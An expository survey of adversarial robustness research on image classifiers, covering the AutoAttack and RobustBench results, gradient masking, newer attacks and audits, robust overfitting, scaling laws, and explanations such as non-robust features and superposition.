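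An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one small network with both. Under attack, it still classifies 32.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its developers proved that no attack within the budget would work on 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 images. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the more accurate networks, RobustBench gives only the upper bound.

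### AutoAttack

RobustBench attacks every model with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, assembled from four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a form of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and sets its own step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- **APGD-DLR** searches in the same way but maximises the "difference of logits ratio". This is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.
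- **FAB**, or Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- **Square Attack** alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that raise the loss. It uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, protects against a numerical failure. Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.17, and PGD can follow its gradient. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the wrong classes' probabilities become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio is −2/3 in both cases.

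An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein give two reasons for using varied attacks. Some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, but in their tests at least one attack worked well on every classifier. Also, two attacks that leave the same robust accuracy may succeed on different images, so together they can find more adversarial examples than either alone.

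AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which makes results comparable and stops developers from testing their own defence with a badly tuned attack. But it can't adapt to an unusual defence, which Carlini and colleagues recommend that attackers do.

### The counts on RobustBench

The table gives RobustBench's figures, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column is the difference between clean and robust accuracy, divided by clean accuracy.

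| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers an attacker can overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 100 |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 49 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 37 |
| Leading model (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 21 |

Attackers can overturn the PGD-trained model's correct answers on 4,310 images, the TRADES model's on 3,184 and the leading model's on 1,997. The PGD and TRADES models have the same architecture, a WideResNet-34-10, but the TRADES figure is for a slightly smaller budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. The leading model, which came from Bartoldson and colleagues' work on scaling laws, is a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Some attacked images may no longer show the class on their label, so some overturned answers may not be mistakes.

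The leaderboard page has no date, and its newest CIFAR-10 entries are from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the Bartoldson model as number one. Robust accuracy on the leaderboard runs from 0% to 73.71%, so a figure caption in *VanillaBench* is wrong to give these CIFAR-10 models a range of 27% to 64%. The same paper's text gives its top model more than 75%, which also contradicts the caption.

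That top model is MeanSparse, which takes the Bartoldson network and adds an operator that flattens small variations in the network's internal values. AutoAttack gave it a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would have made it the leader. RobustBench now lists 73.10%, because an attack modified with BPDA found more adversarial examples. BPDA runs the real model forwards but replaces the operator with a smoother one when computing gradients. With the correction, MeanSparse is slightly less robust than the network it was meant to improve. The same thing happened when its developers added the operator to a different network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. AutoAttack gave the combination 72.08%, and the modified attack lowered this to 68.94%.

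Accuracy fell further for a model with a neural-ODE block, which passes the network's internal values through a differential equation designed to settle at a stable point. This should cancel small disturbances. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary robust network it was built from then lowered that to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

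The largest proportional fall is for "k-winners-take-all", which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, and running two of its component attacks more times reduced this to 7.40%. An attack designed for this defence reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's results for the k-winners-take-all and neural-ODE models as potentially unreliable, but not its result for MeanSparse.

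### Gradient masking in TRADES

These falls are typical of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In the cases above, developers had added an unusual component, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that plain TRADES can also mask gradients, and that whether it does may depend on the random seed.

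Two ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, using identical settings and different seeds. Their robust accuracies under ten steps of PGD were similar, at 24.41% and 28.72%. Under AutoAttack, the first network scored 20.27% and the second only 10.42%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was enough by itself to reduce the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't, so PGD's weaker result on the second network is strong evidence of gradient masking.

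Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. How often this happened depended on the penalty weight, λ, and the batch size. With λ = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size they tried. With λ = 3, all ten were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With λ = 6, only one run was unstable at 128 and none at the larger sizes. A lower learning rate also made instability less common. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable, and it used λ = 1.

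Their explanation is that a model can lower the TRADES penalty either by keeping its output steady throughout the box or by making the loss surface so rugged that the PGD attack used in training can't find the points where the output differs. In the unstable runs, the model seems to have overfitted to that attack. In some epochs (passes through the training data), it even classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones.

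To detect the problem during training, they use a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^{k}) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^{k})\|_1 - \langle x^{k}-x^{0},\, \nabla_x L(x^{k})\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original image and x^k is the point that PGD reached after k steps. If the slope at x^k were the same throughout the box, FOSC would be the amount by which an attacker could still raise the loss from x^k. It is zero at the corner where PGD ends in the two-weight linear example, since no allowed move from that corner raises the loss. A high value means PGD converged poorly.

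Some unstable runs recovered without help, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large change in the parameters. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. They also exclude any version of the model with a high FOSC from selection. With the same seeds, these changes raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in the stable runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, because much of the earlier figure came from PGD overstating the model's robustness.

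The evidence that masking occurs is stronger than the evidence for its cause, which comes largely from one unstable run. In that run, the gradient of the penalty term spiked just as FOSC began to rise, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. The finding doesn't invalidate the TRADES figure on RobustBench, because AutoAttack includes the attack that reveals the masking. Developers who use only PGD to choose between versions of a model are at greater risk, because they may pick the masked one.

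### Stronger and broader searches

PGD can also miss adversarial examples when the gradients are sound, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly. Robey and colleagues constructed examples where this happens. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, looked for such points in trained networks and named them "high-loss non-adversarial examples". In one case, PGD reached a loss of 1.20 without causing a mistake, while another attack on the same image succeeded with a loss of 1.06.

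On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, even though PGD reached a higher average loss on those images. Such images made up 1.5% to 3% of the total across the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) is an attack that works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage lowers the probability of one of the lower-ranked classes, starting with the second most probable and then the third, so that probability collects on a single wrong class. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

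Liu and colleagues report attack success rates that include images the model already got wrong, so subtracting these rates from 100% gives robust accuracy. For a PGD-trained ResNet-34, robust accuracy was 43.45% after 500 steps of PGD, 41.21% after 500 steps of SDM and 41.30% under AutoAttack. Replacing the APGD part of AutoAttack with SDM lowered it to 40.98%, meaning the model misclassified 32 more images out of 10,000 than under the usual AutoAttack.

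The choice of attack matters more for MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. MART's robust accuracy was 51.53% under PGD, 45.57% under SDM and 44.90% under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD would have shown MART 8 points ahead of ordinary PGD training, but its lead under AutoAttack was less than 4 points. SDM's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. On one large ImageNet model, SDM was almost as effective and took about 3 hours instead of 112.

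All of these figures are for a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, prefer to measure robustness as a curve. For each image, they look for the smallest change that causes a mistake and record its size, d(x). Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images for which d(x) is larger than ε:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

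In the linear example, the smallest adversarial ℓ∞ change to the input (0.5, 0.3) is 0.233, so the input counts as robust at every budget below that. An image the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero. An attack can only overestimate the smallest distance, so the whole curve is an upper bound, and more computation can only lower it. If a quick test of a new defence already gives a curve below the curve from a thorough test of an old one, testing the new defence for longer can't raise its curve.

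They combined several attacks of this kind into a fixed ensemble. They divided computation among the attacks using 17 robust models, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack would gain the most for the extra computation. They then tested the ensemble on 13 other models, with 1,000 images for each. Under ℓ2, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual budget and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The RobustBench counts at 8/255 would therefore barely change with the new ensemble.

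The models' ranking depends more on the budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. Scionis and colleagues also score each attack by how close it comes to the best result from their pool. This comparison favours their ensemble, because its members come from that pool and most of AutoAttack's don't. The pool also contains only attacks that use gradients, so a defence with masked gradients could make them all fail. AutoAttack's Square Attack is a safer test for such a defence.

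### Mislabelled training images as probes

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) keeps the standard attack but runs it on different images. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and later check how much the model reveals about them.

In their version, an auditor first trains a reference model and uses it to find training images that are probably easy to attack. The score for each image is

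$$s(x) = m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

where m(x) is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. This is the lowest margin an attacker could reach if the model were linear. For the linear classifier it would be 0.7 − 3ε. The auditor takes the images with the lowest scores, usually 1% of the training set, and replaces each label with the class that the reference model ranked highest among the wrong ones. After training a new model on this data, the auditor keeps the canaries for which the model learned the wrong label, and runs PGD to push each of them back to its true class.

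On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the model adversarially trained with PGD learned the wrong label for 67% of its canaries, and the attack restored the true class for 91% of those. A conventional attack on correctly classified test images worked only 37% of the time. The TRADES model learned 98% of the wrong labels, and the attack reversed 64% of them, compared with 39% for the conventional attack. The canaries also needed smaller changes, and a budget of 4/255 reversed 61% of them in the PGD-trained model.

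Jung and Szyller interpret the gap as a weakness that standard tests miss. But perturbing a misclassified image so that the network assigns its true class is the same as making a hypocritical example, and Tao and colleagues had already found that such perturbations correct most of the ordinary mistakes of PGD-trained and TRADES networks. Training on the correctly labelled images pushes the network towards assigning a canary its true class, so the prediction for a canary should be easier to change than the prediction for a correctly classified image.

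A control in the same paper supports this reading. When Jung and Szyller chose canaries at random for TRADES, the attack still reversed 52% to 54% of those the model had learned. Much of the gap between 39% and 64% therefore seems to come from the false labels, and the rest from choosing vulnerable images. The audit is better evidence about how easily an attack can reverse planted mistakes than about how many correct answers it can overturn.

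The audit also covered two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries. None of the attacks succeeded inside a certified radius.

### Worst-case and random perturbations

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if a single allowed perturbation fools the model, however rare such perturbations are. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random one leaves the answer correct:

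$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

where f(x + δ) is the model's answer on the perturbed image, y is the correct class, and δ is random noise within a stated budget.

The two measures can differ greatly. If a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights of equal size m, an attacker who changes each of the 3,072 input values by ε can shift its score by 3,072εm. If each value instead changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only 32εm, or 96 times smaller. A model may therefore have an adversarial example near every image even though random changes almost never produce one.

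*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on both measures in a benchmark, PRBench. The table shows its results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. A noise budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255. The probabilistic scores count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns show those scores multiplied by clean accuracy, which estimates the share of all images that the model classifies correctly under noise, ignoring any mistakes that the noise corrects.

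| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, noise 0.03 | PR, noise 0.1 | All images, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 61.65 | 92.6 | 58.5 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 82.32 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 96.59 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 96.33 | 83.0 | 80.3 |

The ordinary model fails on every image under AutoAttack, yet random noise of about the same size changes only 2.4% of its correct answers. For the PGD-trained model, the figure is 0.4%. PRBench concludes that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggests there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

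The last two columns count against that conclusion. At a noise budget of 0.03, the ordinary model classifies about 93% of all images correctly and the PGD-trained one about 84%, because adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points. At the larger budget of 0.1, PGD training overtakes both ordinary training and training with uniform noise, but a network trained with Gaussian noise had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and a probabilistic score of 92.14%, which works out at 86% of all images. Training with noise looks like the better choice for a developer who expects only random disturbances. It gives no protection against someone who searches for the worst case, as the zeros under AutoAttack show for the uniform version.

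### The cost in clean accuracy

The same loss of clean accuracy appears across RobustBench. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models with ordinarily trained models, and its tables show how much the accuracy gap depends on the choice of comparison. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to best ordinary model, ten most robust only |
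|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

Comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best models also have better architectures and sometimes much more training data. Comparing similar architectures is fairer, although about half of these matches are approximate. For CIFAR-100, using only the ten exact matches reduces the accuracy gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points.

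The averages also mix very different defences. The small certified network, which gives up accuracy for a proof of robustness, has the largest loss on CIFAR-10, at 54.77 points. An ensemble that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has the smallest, at 4.27 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model, the Bartoldson network, is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images than the original PGD-trained one, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. Size isn't the only reason for such gains. RobustBench lists a much smaller WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, that reaches 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, the same architecture reaches 96.0% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so robust training lowers clean accuracy by about 3.6 points here, even though the robust network had the extra images.

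## Experiments on which images stay vulnerable and why

A benchmark measures how many images an attacker can exploit, but it doesn't show what those images have in common or why training failed to protect them. To investigate, researchers change one part of training at a time or examine a network after training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that long adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving, so developers often train for as long as they can. The paper describes a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced after 100 and 150 epochs. The network's robust error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first reduction but rose to 51.4% by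 the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

The same thing happened on other datasets. The table gives robust error in per cent under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
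| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

TRADES also overfits. Its robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let training run to the end. Larger networks had a lower robust error at their best point, but they also got worse afterwards. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly made the error curve smoother but did not stop the overfitting, and the robust error at the best point was higher.

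The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and their ResNet-18 had a robust error of 46.9%. This was almost the same as the 46.7% they got when they used the test images to choose the stopping point.

Early stopping also changes the comparison between the two standard methods, PGD training and TRADES. On RobustBench, the TRADES network is nine points more robust than the original PGD-trained network, which has the same architecture. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, trained that architecture with PGD, kept the most robust checkpoint, and measured 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly above the TRADES network's score. Most of the nine-point gap therefore seems to come from when and how the developers trained the older network, and little from the TRADES loss.

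In principle, fitting the training images closely need not be harmful. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some large networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still perform well on new attacked images, under conditions such as well-separated classes. The networks in the proof are constructed by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find one.

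### Memorising random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested how much a network can memorise under attack by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A network can score well on such data only by memorising every image, and adversarial training also requires it to give the random label throughout the box around each image. With true labels, PGD adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD adversarial training failed to learn the labels, and changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget didn't help.

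The TRADES result means that the network has enough capacity to fit arbitrary labels around 50,000 images, at least when tested with a ten-step PGD attack. TRADES sometimes masks gradients, so a stronger attack might give a lower figure. Still, limited capacity is unlikely to be why adversarial examples survive on the training images.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the first term of the TRADES loss, which uses unaltered images. For about 25 epochs, the TRADES network learned the random labels of the clean images while its robust accuracy stayed flat. It learned to resist attacks only after that. PGD adversarial training has to fit attacked images from the start, and its gradients change abruptly when the parameters move slightly. To test this explanation, they started with the ordinary loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the PGD loss,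 and the network then learned the random labels. This experiment is better evidence than the gradient measurements because it changes the suspected cause directly.

Jung and Szyller's canaries fit the same pattern, since TRADES learned far more of the wrong labels than PGD adversarial training did.

Dong and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting to memorisation. Some training images lie close to a decision boundary and may look ambiguous after an attack, yet training still pushes the model to predict the original label with full confidence. In their experiments, discouraging overconfident predictions removed much of the overfitting.

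### Uneven margins

Adversarial training minimises an average over the training images. A network can lower that average by becoming much safer on some images while becoming more vulnerable on others, which Li and Spratling call the "robust shortcut". They measure an image's vulnerability as the rise in loss that an attack causes:

$$\mathrm{AV}(x) = L(x+\delta) - L(x)$$

During PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, vulnerability became more uneven across the training images. It rose for the most vulnerable tenth and fell below zero for the least vulnerable tenth, meaning that the attack made those images easier to classify.

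Li and Spratling then took the most robust version of this network and moved each training image further and further in the direction that PGD had found. About 20% of the images changed class within the budget. Around half kept their class at twice the budget, and about 14% kept it at roughly 30 times the budget of 8/255, a change that can take a colour value almost from one end of its scale to the other. People can hardly recognise some of these images, but the network still gives the original class with high confidence. This is the same kind of insensitivity as in invariance-based examples.

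These huge margins hold only in the direction that PGD found. For these images, the loss can fall in that direction, which makes it a poor choice for an attack. A different direction might change the prediction with a much smaller perturbation, so an image with a margin of 30 times the budget isn't necessarily safe from every attack of that size.

To test whether uneven vulnerability among training images contributes to robust overfitting, Li and Spratling trained the network for ten more epochs with an added penalty on the changes an attack made to the logits. The penalty applied only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The share of training images with a vulnerability of at least 1 fell from 12.38% to 0.14%, and robust accuracy on test images rose from 51.78% to 55.95%. This supports the link, but the penalty also makes the network's output smoother, which could improve robustness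 by itself. Adding training images instead raised robust accuracy to 57.68% while leaving vulnerability almost as uneven as before, so a gain of this size does not require evenness.

### The blind-spot attack

A simpler idea is that adversarial training protects images that resemble the training data and fails on those that don't. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, a different group from the one behind TRADES, tested this idea on networks trained with PGD. Raw pixel differences are a poor guide to how alike two images are, so they compared the values inside a neural network. The distance from a test image x to the training set is

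$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\right\|_2$$

where h(x) is the list of values in one of the network's later layers, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th closest training image by this measure. They used the five closest images.

Attacks succeeded more often on test images that were further from the training set. The trend appeared on CIFAR-10 and on two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). It held whether h came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

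Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. A training image is its own closest match, yet Li and Spratling could successfully attack about 20% of training images within the budget. Their network's robust accuracy on test images was about 52%, so test images failed under attack more than twice as often, even allowing for those the network misclassifies without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues turned their idea into an attack. They first adjust the contrast and background of a test image:

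$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

Zhang and colleagues treat the altered image x′ = αx + β as a new natural image and search for an adversarial example near it. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black becomes −0.2 and white stays at 0.5, so a white digit on black becomes a white digit on dark grey. People can still read it, and the network's accuracy on MNIST is 98.1% on the altered digits, compared with 98.2% on the originals. But the attack's success rate rises from 9.70% to 99.95%, even though they cut the perturbation budget from 0.3 to 0.21 to allow for the lower contrast.

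They expected the altered images to lie far from the training data, but the distances hardly changed. Their MNIST results suggest another explanation. In the table, brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the fourth column is the new background brightness plus the budget.

| α | β | Budget | Brightest background the attacker can reach | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70 |
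| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95 |

Attack success rises steadily with the brightness the attacker can reach. During training, PGD could brighten a black background only to 0.30, and the network's protection seems to fail just above that level. The Fashion-MNIST results follow almost the same order, from 6.4% success at a reachable brightness of 0.10, the training limit there, to 62.6% at 0.20. The grey background therefore acts much like a larger budget. This still fits the general claim that adversarial training protects only what it covers, but the relevant limit here is on pixel brightness, which a distance between internal values doesn't detect.

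### Scaling laws

If coverage is the problem, more training images should help, as the sample-complexity theorem also suggests. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They trained networks with TRADES on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 and varied three things:

- the size of the network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters;
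- the number of training images, from 5 million to 100 million;
- the quality of the images, measured by FID, a score of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. It ranged from 35.54 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best, and a score of 0 would mean a perfect match.

Each network saw almost every image only once, so the errors that remained can't be due to repeated training on the same images. One of their fitted formulas for the loss is, in slightly simplified notation,

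$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{q}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{p}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, although better images lower it. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

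The fit suggests that network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. A larger training run then produced the model that leads RobustBench.

With perfect images and unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their own small study that people classify attacked images about as accurately. They estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match people, which would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to up to a billion times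 more computation than anyone had tried.

The level at which accuracy stops improving also depends on the formula. Another of their fits describes the lowest loss at each amount of computation with a power law that has no constant term. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the lowest possible loss of 0.55 or 0.56 given by the two formulas with a constant term. The measurements are strong evidence of slow improvement over the range tested, but much weaker evidence of a ceiling at 90%. Both estimates also assume the training methods of 2024.

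### Non-robust features and bugs

Scaling laws predict how many adversarial examples will survive, but not what the surviving perturbations do to the network. A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential answer. They perturbed images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with its wrong class, and trained a new network on the results. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network did much better than chance on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes. These patterns are called non-robust features because a small change to the image can add or remove them.

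Nakkiran replied in the same year that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern and are just faults in one particular network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. Training on ordinary adversarial examples with random wrong labels gave 62.0% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 11.3% for training on examples designed not to work on other networks. They conclude that both kinds exist, and call the second kind "adversarial bugs".

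To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting points. They average the four networks' outputs on the original image and on the attacked image, and measure the distance between the two averages. They divide this distance by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved to get a score. A score near 0 means that the perturbation has little effect beyond the attacked network, so it counts as a bug. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class.

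The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.05, in per cent.

| ℓ∞ budget of the attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4 | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3 | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.1 | 26.1 |
| 16/255 | – | 18.1 |
| 32/255 | – | 2.3 |

In both networks, bugs are more common than features under weak attacks, but features become more common as the budget grows. This shift happens at larger budgets in the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, about a quarter of the examples that still succeed against that network look like bugs. The proportion depends on the cutoff between bugs and features, and is 9% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.10. Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

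An experiment with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) supports the distinction. SAM trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly, whereas adversarial training keeps the loss low when the inputs change. With an attack budget of 1/255, SAM cut the share of scores below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features was 0.013, or about 3/255, with or without SAM, compared with 0.051, or about 13/255, in the adversarially trained network. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust, while adversarial training does both.

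Crawford and colleagues also tested whether bugs explain why ordinary training on the "robust dataset" of Ilyas and colleagues leaves networks vulnerable to attack. The dataset's images were meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. In the replication, ordinary training on such images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks should have had low scores, but fewer than 10% scored below 0.10. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images.

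### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 features that don't interfere with each other. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually do little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.1 moves the target by only 0.01, but raising all 50 by the same amount moves it by 0.5.

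Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the models stored more of them in superposition. Vulnerability generally rose too, but it dipped where the models stored features in opposite pairs. When they trained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, superposition fell. In these models, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

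The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can adjust their superposition. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's values from a small number of active features, and should do so less accurately when there is more superposition. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit many overlaps at once.

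Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of a reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct other than less superposition, meaning that their features overlap less. Another possible reason is that these networks' internal values vary in fewer directions, which would make reconstruction easier whether or not the features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

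If superposition is the main cause, robustness reduces a network's capacity, because the network stores fewer overlapping features. That would fit the gains from larger networks in the scaling study. The random-label experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, since memorising 50,000 images is a different task from storing features that work on new ones.

### Transfer from adversarially trained models

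An adversarial example transfers if it fools a network other than the one used to make it. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) asked whether adversarial training affects transfer. They assembled ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images using small versions of four architectures, then tested them on eight larger ones. The table gives the target networks' average accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean better transfer.

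| Source of the examples | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Adversarial examples made using adversarially trained networks worked better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets than those made using ordinary networks, and the adversarially trained targets were the most affected. Awad and colleagues attribute this to shared features. Maps of which pixels influence the prediction show that an adversarially trained network relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relies more on feather texture and background. Networks that depend on the same parts of an object would share weaknesses. They warn that a developer who releases a robust model may give attackers a better tool against everyone else's models.

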